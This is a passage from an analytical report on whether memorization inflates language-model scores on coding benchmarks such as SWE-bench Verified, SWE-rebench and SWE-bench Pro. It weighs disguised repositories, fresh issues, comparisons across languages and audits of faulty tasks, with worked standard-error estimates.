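0.24 × 17.27 = 4.1 points

or four to five tasks out of 110. If one task in ten changed from solved to unsolved or back just by chance, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points. The test could therefore easily have missed a loss of this size. It is also likely that the 19 solved tasks were mostly easy ones, where the issue makes the location of the bug fairly obvious and the names matter less.

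The amount of work the model did is more convincing than its score.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Actions, original | Actions, disguised | Increase in text read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.3 | 19.8 | 255% |
| Fresh issues | 15.8 | 17.1 | 22% |

The disguise added far more work on Verified than on the fresh issues, although the model had previously needed fewer actions on Verified. If the strange names simply made any repository harder to navigate, the increase should have been similar on both sets. The model seems to have been taking shortcuts in the familiar repositories that the disguise took away. Among the fresh issues, Chen and colleagues saw the largest increases in well-known, long-established projects. The model can't have memorized the fixes to those issues, so this points to familiarity with the repositories. The comparison between the two sets isn't perfect, because the fresh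 issues may come from smaller repositories that take less searching.

Chen and colleagues also applied the disguise to 144 questions from SWE-QA about the code of three Python projects outside SWE-bench (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink). GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and renaming alone accounted for most of the drop. DeepSeek's score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4. These tasks involve no bug fixes to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's training data may have included the projects, but they are much less famous than Django, so some of the drop may well come from the new names themselves.

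### Harder to read without being unfamiliar

Scores can fall even further when the project remains easy to recognize. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, changed the repositories in Verified without changing how the programs behave, in order to test whether models can follow connections between files. They made three changes:

- They replaced direct imports with a chain of four intermediate files.
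- They renamed the file that needed fixing, put a folder with its old name in its place to pass on its contents, and added similar-looking decoy files nearby.
- They moved constants out of the code and into separate data files.

A model could still identify the repository as Django, but it had to read more files. The average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2, and the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

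This 17-point loss is larger than any in Chen and colleagues' study. Memory may have contributed to it, because a model that goes straight to the path it remembers now finds only a folder that points elsewhere. But Li and colleagues set out to make the tasks harder, and they have no control group of fresh issues, so a large drop after behaviour-preserving changes isn't enough to prove memorization.

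The weakest model in their study, GPT-4.1, lost 53% of its successes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16%. Similarly, DeepSeek was the strongest of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested on all 500 tasks, and it lost the smallest share. Stronger models may cope better with confusing code, but they also have less need to rely on memory, so this pattern fits either explanation.

The losses of 19% and 24% that Chen and colleagues found for the two GPT models may be too high for the same models working at full effort. In Li and colleagues' *RepoMirage*, GPT-5 resolved 65.0% of the original Verified tasks with mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that lets the model run shell commands. Chen and colleagues used the same harness, but their GPT-5.1 resolved only 44.6%. It wrote about 2,200 tokens per task, compared with 14,500 for DeepSeek, and a model that writes so little may depend more on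 recognizing where to look.

### Changing the request instead of the code

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do worse when issues look more like the requests people type to a coding assistant. They compared SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 real requests and found that 88% of the requests, but only 7% of the benchmark tasks, gave little or no information beyond a description of the problem.

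Researchers rewrote 381 tasks from two benchmarks. For example, a Django issue became a one-line request to add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command. Across seven models, the average share of tasks resolved was 6.4 percentage points lower on the rewritten tasks than on the originals.

Missing information caused most of this loss. When Kim and colleagues changed only the style and kept all the information, four models' scores didn't change on average for bug fixes and fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points for feature requests. But when they removed the description of how the program should behave from an already shortened bug report, scores fell by 8 points. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that wording hardly matters, even though the new style was much further from the original. In both studies, the reworded text keeps enough technical detail for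 a model to recognize a familiar bug.

The short requests could also be used to test memory, because a model that remembers the original issue can fill in what the request leaves out. If models remember Verified better than Pro, removing information should reduce their performance less on Verified. Kim and colleagues' main results combine the two benchmarks, so they don't show whether this happens. They also combine languages. Python makes up 55% of the tasks, and the rest are in three other languages and all come from Pro.

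*XYEval* (2026) also changes requests in Verified and Pro, but it adds misleading suggestions to test whether models follow bad advice, not to measure memorization.

### Evidence from Java

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply outside Python. The nearest equivalent in another language is *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), which uses Java bugs from Defects4J and GitBug-Java instead of SWE-bench-style tasks. Models fixed fewer bugs after changes that preserved the code's behaviour, especially in Defects4J, the older and better-known collection. Renaming was among the most harmful changes, particularly for Claude 3.7.

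For three smaller open models, the study also measured how well each model predicted the code, which is a rough sign of whether the code was in its training data. The performance losses had only small to medium correlations with this measure. Familiarity with the code therefore seems to help in Java too, and renaming the code would probably lower scores on a Java benchmark.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the only direct comparison between Verified and a benchmark in another language. It separates the tasks a model has probably seen from those it probably hasn't and compares the scores, without disguising anything.

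The researchers first check whether a model knows the repository by asking it to complete pieces of code that recur in the project but contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. Every commercial model they analyzed passed this test for the repositories in both Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, so the models have evidently seen the Java projects as well as the Python ones.

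Wu and colleagues then look at each project as it stood when the model's training data ended. If the fixed code was still there, they assume the model saw it and count the task as contaminated. If developers had since removed or substantially rewritten the code, they count the task as clean.

They report the change in score for the top ten entries on each benchmark's leaderboard as of October 2025. The averages below are calculated from their counts of solved tasks. The last row compares tasks of the same rated difficulty, because a larger share of the clean tasks in Verified are hard.

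| | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 128 |
| Clean tasks (depending on the model) | 149–174 | 58–71 |
| Average score, all tasks | 73.4% | 21.4% |
| Average score, clean tasks | 67.0% | 15.8% |
| Loss in points | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Loss in points, adjusted for difficulty | 3.3 | 5.9 |

The gap between Python and Java is a difference in points, and the largest losses in points are nearly equal, at 8.3 on Verified and 8.7 in Java. Wu and colleagues compare losses as a share of the original score. They conclude that contamination affects Multi-SWE-bench more severely, because its entries lose up to 55.9% of their score, compared with at most 11.8% on Verified. But the Java scores were low to begin with, so a loss of a few points is a large share of them.

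On these figures, memorization adds about as much to the Java scores as to the Python ones, so it explains little or none of Python's lead. The estimate is very rough, partly because there are so few Java tasks that the difference between the Python and Java losses has a standard error of up to 5 points. The two leaderboards also feature different models. Most of the top entries on Verified use Claude 4 models, while the Java entries use older ones such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1.

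A model could have learned the fix for a clean task from the original pull request or from an older copy of the project, in which case the true effect of memory is larger than the table suggests. On the other hand, developers may be more likely to rewrite code that is hard to get right, so the clean tasks could be harder in ways the difficulty ratings don't capture.

Even so, the Java results are a good reason not to subtract Chen and colleagues' losses of 6 to 14 points from the Python lead. Doing so would assume that the same disguise would not lower scores in other languages. Nobody appears to have tried it on Multi-SWE-bench or SWE-bench Multilingual, so the loss in Java, Go, Rust or TypeScript is unknown.

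## Comparing old and fresh Python issues

Disguising a repository may make its tasks harder even for a model that has memorized nothing. Researchers can avoid that problem by testing a model on issues that users reported after its training ended. If memorization raises Python scores, the model should do worse on these fresh issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Models score much lower on newer Python issues, but these tasks often need larger fixes and nobody has screened them by hand, so most of the drop could come from difficulty.

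When one model attempts both the old and the fresh issues with the same harness, its skill in Python can't explain a lower score on the fresh ones. The drop measures memorization only if the fresh issues are exactly as hard as the old ones and their tests are equally fair.

### Scores on newer issues

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a set of 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, with issues dating from January 2024 to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands did best, resolving 19.25%. Entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard often allow far more attempts per task, so the researchers also ran Verified with the same settings, and Claude resolved 43.20%. The 24-point drop has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

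The first version of *SWE-rebench* has 294 tasks from 169 Python repositories, all based on issues reported in 2025. Every model uses the same simple harness and attempts each task five times. For seven open models, the paper compares results on SWE-bench Verified with results on the issues from March and April 2025.

| Model | Verified | March–April 2025 | Drop in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
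| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 | 35% |

The December version of DeepSeek-V3 makes a good worked example, because it came out before anyone reported these issues. Its score fell by 13.3 points. The paper gives errors of 0.52 and 1.44 points for the two scores, which would make the drop look very precise, but these errors cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. A different selection of tasks would change the scores much more. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks in this window, but the shares of tasks that each model solved at least once all fit a total of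 105. Treating each task as a simple pass or fail, the standard error of the drop is

√(0.352 × 0.648 / 500 + 0.219 × 0.781 / 105) = 0.046

or 4.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 22 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, but its size is very uncertain. (Averaging five runs makes the true error slightly smaller, while the concentration of Verified's tasks in a few repositories makes it larger.)

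Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 largely removes the effect of task difficulty, because both attempted the same tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on Verified. On the fresh tasks, it scored 2.6 points higher on those from January and 0.6 points lower on those from March and April. The March version may have learned more about Verified, or it may have improved generally and had some bad luck on the roughly 220 fresh tasks.

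### Why the newer tasks may be harder

The median gold patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines across two files, compared with about 15 lines in a single function in SWE-bench. Claude did much worse on tasks with larger patches. It resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose gold patch changes fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose patch touches at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none of those involving seven or more files. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the Verified results this way, so the two sets can't be matched by patch size.

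Screening probably matters even more. OpenAI's screening raised GPT-4o's score from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. SWE-bench-Live checks automatically that the tests run reliably and that the human fix passes them, but no one checks whether the issue is clear or the tests are fair. If screening by hand raised Claude's score by the same proportion, the result would be

19.25 × 33.2 / 16 = 39.9%

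which is only 3 points below its score on Verified. The multiplier could be quite different for another model and another set of tasks. Still, a drop of 24 points is about what a change in screening could produce without any help from memory.

*SWE-rebench* trained a language model on the OpenAI reviewers' ratings so that it could rate new tasks. The model agreed with the reviewers on difficulty 81% of the time but on test quality only 67%, and it caught 42% of the cases that the reviewers had marked as having poor tests. The benchmark's filters use only the difficulty rating. The paper acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, and that this can lower scores relative to hand-checked benchmarks.

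Other filters make the fresh tasks easier. SWE-rebench excluded patches that change more than three files, and issues that are very short or very long. It also excluded tasks whose tests fail at the start because of a missing name or import. OpenAI later found this fault in the Pylint task that requires a `get_annotation` function, so SWE-rebench may be cleaner than Verified in this one respect.

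These choices can change scores by several points even between two sets of recent issues. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks but only 13% to 15% of a 300-task subset of SWE-bench-Live, depending on the harness. Both results come from the same model, so its memory and skill were the same.

A project's age could also matter. Developers may fix the obvious bugs in the early years and leave the obscure ones, which would make a 2025 issue in SymPy harder than one from 2018. This is plausible, but neither study measures it. In SWE-bench-Live, the success rate shows no clear trend between early 2024 and early 2025, but that period is too short to reveal much about a project that is 15 or 20 years old.

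### Newer issues from the same repositories

Of the SWE-bench-Live tasks, 216 come from eight of the 12 SWE-bench repositories. Claude resolved 22.96% of these, compared with 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other repositories. The drop from Verified to those other repositories therefore splits into two parts:

43.20 − 18.89 = (43.20 − 22.96) + (22.96 − 18.89) = 20.2 + 4.1

Resolve rates differ by about 20 points between old and newer issues in SWE-bench's own repositories, and by 4 points between those repositories and the rest. The file-naming test by Liang and colleagues gave a similar split for o3. But resolve rates depend on the tests, and the 20-point gap also includes the change from screened to unscreened tasks, so recall of specific issues can't account for all of it.

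The projects also differ. Nearly half of Verified comes from Django, but none of the 216 newer tasks do, and 210 of the newer tasks come from Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray.

Zhang and colleagues take the 4-point difference as a sign that models and harnesses have overfitted to the SWE-bench repositories. The difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be chance, but repository size gives some reason to take it seriously. The SWE-bench repositories average 744 files, against 383 for the others. Elsewhere in SWE-bench-Live, larger projects have lower scores, and those with more than 500 files rarely exceed 5%. Claude did much better on the SWE-bench repositories than their size would suggest. Familiarity with these projects could explain that, but so could the good documentation and well-kept code that the SWE-bench team looked for when choosing them.

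### Issues from before and after the training cutoff

The comparison by date within SWE-bench-Live is better controlled than the comparison with Verified, because every task went through the same automated process. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended no later than November 2024. If Claude had memorized fixes from before then, its score should have fallen on issues from early 2025. Instead, it dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and then recovered. With roughly 250 tasks per quarter, each quarterly score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so memorization could still have a small effect.

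The dates also show that about two thirds of the issues in SWE-bench-Live were public by November 2024, so they were not fresh for Claude if its training data ran up to then. Publication before the cutoff therefore can't by itself explain the 24-point drop. Memory could explain it only if Claude remembered many of the fixes in Verified but few of those from 2024. That is possible, since half of the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and people have had years to copy and discuss the fixes. SWE-bench also republished them in 2023.

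The original SWE-bench paper also found that difficulty did not depend on the date of the issue, but that result can't rule out a memory effect either. Claude 2 scored only 0.64 points lower on the newer tasks, but that is 13% of its score. The same proportional loss would lower the score of a model that resolves 80% of the tasks by more than 10 points.

### When the issue contains the answer

An early study of fresh issues shows how scores can drop without memorization. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote with SWE-agent and that passed all the tests in the original SWE-bench. For 82 of them (32.67%), the solution was already in the issue or its comments. One SymPy issue included the exact code change that the project later adopted.

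A model that had never seen SymPy could have copied that change straight from the prompt. Copying raises the score without memorization, and it would work just as well on an issue reported yesterday. A leaked answer makes a task easier, so it belongs with difficulty in the comparison. It can also produce a gap between languages if issue reports in one benchmark include fixes more often than those in another.

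SWE-bench's basic setup gives models only the issue text, although Aleithan and colleagues write that models also receive the comments. Some of the 82 leaks may therefore have been in comments that GPT-4 didn't see during the test, but the paper doesn't separate leaks in issues from leaks in comments. A model could still have learned the answers in those comments during training, which would count as memory. Selecting tasks for Verified didn't reduce the problem, since 37 of the 112 Verified tasks that GPT-4 passed had leaked solutions, again about a third.

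Another 78 of the 251 patches passed although they were wrong or incomplete, or changed different code from the gold patch. Removing these and the leaks leaves 91 patches, which reduces GPT-4's score from the published 12.47% to 3.97%. Part of this drop comes from 35 of the 286 published successes that the researchers had already set aside because the logs didn't show that every test had passed, rather than because of leaks or weak tests.

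They then collected 548 newer tasks with SWE-bench's own scripts and removed any with a leaked solution. The issues date from November 2023 to August 2024, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. The tasks cover 11 of the 12 SWE-bench repositories, all except Django, which tracks its issues outside GitHub.

GPT-4 with SWE-agent produced three patches on the newer tasks that the researchers accepted as correct, a rate of 0.55%. The published rate on the older tasks was 12.47%, but the fair comparison is with 3.97%, the rate after leaks and bad patches are excluded there too. The drop is then 3.4 points, or about 86%, which is too large to be chance. The newer tasks could still have been harder, and they include no Django issues, which changes the mix of projects.

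For another harness, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, the paper compares a published score of 18.83% with 3.83% on the newer tasks, but the published score counts every patch that passes the tests, while the newer score counts only the patches the researchers judged correct. Counting every passing patch, AutoCodeRover resolved about 8% of the newer tasks. (The paper gives a total of 42 passing patches, but its categories add up to 46.) The drop is then about 11 points instead of 15, including whatever AutoCodeRover gained from leaked answers in the old tasks.

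### The fresh issues of 2026

The SWE-rebench team still collects new Python tasks for a public leaderboard. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the SWE-bench team ran current models on its own benchmark in February 2026, using a single harness. The table shows three models that appear in both sets of results. The scores deserve some caution because they come second-hand from the news site AI-Radar (2026) and from *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (gu-log, 2026), a blog post written by an AI model.

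| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2026 (48 tasks) | SWE-rebench, February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 39.6% | 54.6% |

Scores are 24 to 36 points lower on the January tasks than on Verified. On the February tasks, they are about 10 points lower than on Verified for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, and 21 points lower for MiniMax M2.5. The models and their Verified scores are the same in both comparisons, so memory of Verified can't have changed between the two months. GLM-5's score on fresh issues rose by 21 points from January to February, about twice the February gap between its fresh and Verified scores.

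With around 50 tasks per month, each score has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so luck could account for part of the rise. The method also changed. SWE-rebench (2026), the leaderboard page, explains that the prompt no longer included demonstrations from February because modern models don't need them. If removing them raised scores, the January drop was partly due to the harness.

The team has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. A score of 65% on 110 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is smaller than before but still too large to measure a small memorization effect.

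By June 2026, the *SWE-rebench leaderboard* had grown to 860 tasks, divided by month (Andriushchenko, 2026). Researchers could run one model on every month's tasks and check whether its score falls after its training cutoff. If half of the tasks fell on each side of the cutoff, the difference in scores would have a standard error of a little over 3 percentage points. Unlike in any comparison with Verified, all the tasks would have been collected the same way. But the test would measure memory of recent fixes, which may be much weaker than memory of the older and more widely copied fixes in Verified.

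Comparing scores on a fresh benchmark with scores on Verified has become even less useful for the newest models. Vals AI (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on Verified as of September 2026. If one in ten tasks on a fresh benchmark were impossible to pass fairly, even a perfect programmer would score at most 90%, and the 7-point drop from Opus 5's Verified score would look like memorization.

### Popularity as a stand-in for exposure

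If memorization matters, a model might do better on more famous projects, because its training data contains more about them. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) found almost no correlation (about 0.12) between a repository's GitHub stars and the effect they were studying, but that effect was not the resolve rate.

Models received 12 code snippets from the repository and could not search for more. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 39.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when the snippets came from about 12 files, and 46.8% when they came from about five, with several snippets from some files. Seeing more of the relevant file could help the model understand the code, but it could also help it recall the fix.

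Adkins and Trapaidze therefore checked whether the improvement was larger in more popular repositories, where they expected more memorization. The improvement was 9 points in Astropy, which has about 4,000 stars, and 10 points in scikit-learn, which has about 60,000. They conclude that memorization doesn't appear to explain the benefit of the deeper snippets, but call this "a check, not a proof".

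The check does not measure how much memorization adds to the scores themselves. If GPT-5.6 Sol has memorized a fix well enough to pass with either set of snippets, both scores rise and the difference between them stays the same. The check is also weak evidence about the difference, because Verified covers only 12 repositories. With so few, a correlation of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.3 and is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in the expected direction.

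Stars are also a poor measure of exposure among projects like these. They count the GitHub users who bookmarked a project, while a model's exposure depends on how often the project's code and discussions of it appear in the training data. All 12 projects were among the 100 most downloaded Python packages, so even the least starred is well known compared with most software. Every copy of the published SWE-bench dataset also contains the Astropy fixes as well as the scikit-learn ones, regardless of how many stars each project has.

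## Comparing languages under equal conditions

The studies of fresh issues cover only Python, so they can't show how well models do on comparable tasks in other languages. In most comparisons between languages, different teams chose and screened the Python tasks and the tasks in other languages. SWE-PolyBench avoided this in 2025 by building all its tasks the same way, and Python still led, but some of the harnesses it used handled other languages badly. Newer studies repeat the comparison with stronger models and less Python-specific harnesses. Python comes first in some of them, but JavaScript ties with it in one and Java beats it in another.

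### Five languages from one pipeline

*SWE-rebench V2* builds tasks in 20 languages with one automated procedure. A language model works out how to install each project and run its tests. The software then checks the tests against the human fix, as SWE-bench does, and three other models screen out unclear issues. For a trial, the researchers drew 60 tasks at random in each of five languages, and seven models attempted each of them three times with mini-SWE-agent.

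| Model | Python | JavaScript | Rust | Go | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1% | 26.7% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 26.1% | 26.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.6% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 21.7% | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 24.4% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
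| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Average | 24.0% | 23.7% | 21.1% | 13.2% | 8.8% |

Averaged over the seven models, Python and JavaScript are level, whereas Python was 47 points ahead of JavaScript in *Multi-SWE-bench*. Rust is 3 points behind Python, Go 11 and Scala 15. Averaging doesn't remove much of the noise, because all seven models attempted the same 60 tasks, and each average probably has a standard error of 3 or 4 points. The lower scores in Go and Scala are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the order of the top three languages could easily change with another sample of tasks.

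Claude Opus 4.5 does score higher in Python, by 7 points over Rust and 9 over JavaScript. Its 95% intervals overlap widely (24% to 48% in Python, 18% to 39% in Rust and 16% to 37% in JavaScript), and each lead has a standard error of about 8 points.

Two of these models also have scores on the better-known Verified and Multilingual benchmarks, which allows a rough check for memorization. *SWE-rebench V2* covers 3,617 repositories, most of them much less famous than Django. If memorization of the 12 SWE-bench repositories were raising the Python scores, Python's lead should be smaller on SWE-rebench V2 than on Verified and Multilingual. The last column of the table compares Python with the average of JavaScript, Rust and Go, which Multilingual also covers.

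| Model | Verified minus Multilingual | Python minus JavaScript, Rust and Go in SWE-rebench V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.5 points | 12.6 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 points | 4.6 points |

The lead is not smaller for either model. The standard errors in the last column are 6 to 7 points, so a moderate decrease could have gone undetected. The harnesses and task quality also differ. But the result is what one would expect if memorization helped about equally on Verified and Multilingual, or hardly at all on either.

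Using lesser-known projects reduces the effect of fame but doesn't remove contamination. The tasks date from 2014 to 2025, so models trained in 2025 could have seen many of the fixes in any of the five languages.

### The same procedure can produce unequal tasks

Using one pipeline for every language doesn't guarantee that the tasks are equally hard or fair. *SWE-rebench V2* requires repositories in widely used languages such as Python, Java and Go to have at least 25 GitHub stars and 15 closed issues, but requires only 10 stars and one closed issue for rarer languages. The model that installs the repositories also gets only one attempt at each and succeeds with about a fifth of them. The remaining projects are therefore easy to install, which may make them typical of one language but unusually simple for another.

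Faulty tests are probably a bigger concern. A language model labeled each task as clean or as having a particular defect, such as tests that require a name the issue doesn't mention. In a comparison of clean and defective tasks with a similar mix of languages and patch sizes, the five reported models resolved an average of 22.4% of the clean tasks and 3.6% of the defective ones.

If these labels are right, defects can't easily explain the low Go scores. To put Go 11 points behind Python, the share of defective tasks would have to be higher in Go by

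11 / 18.8 = 0.59

or 59 percentage points. That would be an enormous difference for tasks that went through the same filter.

The labels may miss most of the defects, though. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), a benchmark by some of the same researchers, covers 13 less common languages, including Scala, Kotlin, Erlang and Haskell. For comparison, the researchers also ran their candidate tasks through the older pipeline and kept only those with a clean label. A newer model then judged 328 of the resulting 364 tasks (90.1%) to be faulty. The hidden tests required undocumented interfaces or exact outputs in 82.4% of the tasks and were too weak to catch some wrong solutions in 88.7%.

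The judge may have been too strict. Two engineers reviewed 65 tasks from different stages of the process and at first agreed on only 40. After discussing their notes, they accepted 14 tasks and rejected 51. The full procedure, which requires all three models to approve a task, accepted only 7 of the 14 tasks the engineers accepted and rejected 49 of the 51 they rejected. Still, the engineers' own rejection rate of 78% suggests that faults are very common even if the judge was too strict.

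Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired such tasks instead of discarding them and measured how much the repairs changed the scores. For 63 tasks, they changed the tests but not the description, so they could grade the same patches twice. Claude Opus 5.5's patches passed 29.1% of the time with the old tests and 67.2% with the repaired ones.

The model and what it had memorized were the same in both gradings, yet its score rose by 38 points, nearly as much as the 43-point gap between Python and the other languages in *Multi-SWE-bench*. Differences in test quality could therefore account for much of a gap that size.

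The 63 tasks include only those that needed repairs and were kept afterwards, so the average effect across a whole benchmark would be smaller. Opus 5.5 helped revise the tests, which may have made them more likely to accept its own solutions. But the score of Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, also doubled, from 15.2% to 31.0%.

The older pipeline seems to have worked particularly badly for some languages. It yielded 2 usable Scala tasks and 6 Kotlin tasks from the candidate pool, while the improved procedure yielded 78 and 86. These counts are from before the final rounds of repair, and a low yield doesn't prove that the surviving tasks are bad. Still, Scala came last in *SWE-rebench V2*, and flaws in its tasks may be part of the reason. On the repaired benchmark, Opus 5.5 resolved 87.0% of the Scala tasks, compared with 81.5% of all tasks, but averaged over all nine models, Scala was about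 5 points below the overall score.

### SWE-bench Pro by language

SWE-bench Pro uses people rather than an automated pipeline to make its tasks fair, and it tries to limit contamination through the choice of code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and split them into three sets:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories;
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which the developers keep private to check for overfitting;
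- 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from startups.

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this legal risk keeps such code out of commercial training data. But anyone can download the code, so the licences only help if model developers choose not to train on it. Anthropic's screen flagged some tasks in Pro as potentially memorized, so the protection is evidently incomplete.

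To avoid hidden requirements, staff added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names and interfaces used in the tests. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%.

The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Models generally did better in Python and Go, and some resolved more than 30% of the tasks in those languages. In JavaScript and TypeScript, models' scores ranged from nearly zero to over 30%. Deng and colleagues summarize this by saying that models are better at Python, but their results for Go are similar.

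Eleven repositories, fewer than three per language on average, are too few to separate the effect of a language from the effect of its projects. Scores also vary widely between repositories. Every model scores below 10% on some, while some models score above 50% on others. One very difficult project would therefore make a language look hard regardless of the models' skill in it. The runs behind the language results were also limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. These limits lower scores most on projects that take many steps to build and test, and the number of steps needed could well depend on the language.

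The private codebases offer a more direct test of memory, because models can't have seen them in training unless the code leaked.

| Model | Public tasks | Private codebases | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 25% |
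| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 27% |

Every model did worse on private code. The public scores in the table come from runs with a $2 limit. Deng and colleagues also report higher public scores, such as 41.8% for GPT-5, apparently from runs with looser limits. They don't specify the limits for the private runs, so the real drop could be larger than the table shows.

Some of this drop may come from memory of the public projects, including general familiarity with them. But startup code may have less documentation and more unusual conventions than a mature open-source project, which would make it harder for any newcomer to work with.

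Breaking down the private scores by language would come close to measuring Python's lead without memorization, since memorization could not raise the scores for Python or the other languages. But Deng and colleagues analyzed only the public tasks in detail, to avoid leaking the private ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

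An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Models with access to the repositories then investigated the flagged tasks repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI found four main faults: tests that demand unstated details, descriptions that leave out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit that covered the whole public set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

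The best score is too high for a model that fails all the unfair tasks. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and these tests make a task easier. That leaves 24.7% of the benchmark with faults that could make a correct solution fail. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7%, so it must pass at least

24.7 − 19.7 = 5.0%

of the benchmark, or about 36 tasks, despite those faults. As on Verified, either memory or good guesses could explain this, and the engineers may also have been too harsh on some tasks.

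OpenAI doesn't break down the faults by language, so their effect on Python's lead is unknown, but it could be large. If 20% of the Python tasks and 40% of the TypeScript tasks were unfair, and a model failed all of these but resolved 80% of the rest in both languages, it would score 64% in Python and 48% in TypeScript. Python would lead by 16 points without any difference in the model's skill or memorization.

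There is some evidence that weak tests are more common in Pro's Python tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening test suites so that they reject wrong patches the original tests let through. On a subset of 150 Pro tasks, the method strengthened the tests for 75% of the Python tasks, compared with 63% for Go, 62% for JavaScript and 18% for TypeScript. Weak tests inflate scores, so they may partly explain Python's position on Pro. The evidence is limited, since the subset contains only 11 TypeScript tasks and the difference between Python and Go has a standard error of about 9 points. The method may also simply be better at writing Python tests.

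### Rebuilding code instead of fixing bugs

*SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from a project's tests instead of its bug reports, so there is no past bug fix for a model to recall. The researchers run a test file, record which functions it uses, and delete the contents of those functions. A language model then describes what the missing code should do, and the model under test has to write that code from the description without seeing the tests. Larger tasks combine the functions used by up to nine test files.

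The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of six languages: Python, Java, Kotlin, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Twelve models attempted all 600 tasks with each of three harnesses. Averaged over the 36 combinations, the resolve rate was highest in Java, at 37.1%, and lowest in JavaScript, at 12.7%. Python was therefore behind Java, whereas in *Multi-SWE-bench* Claude 3.7 Sonnet had resolved a much smaller share of Java tasks than of Python tasks.

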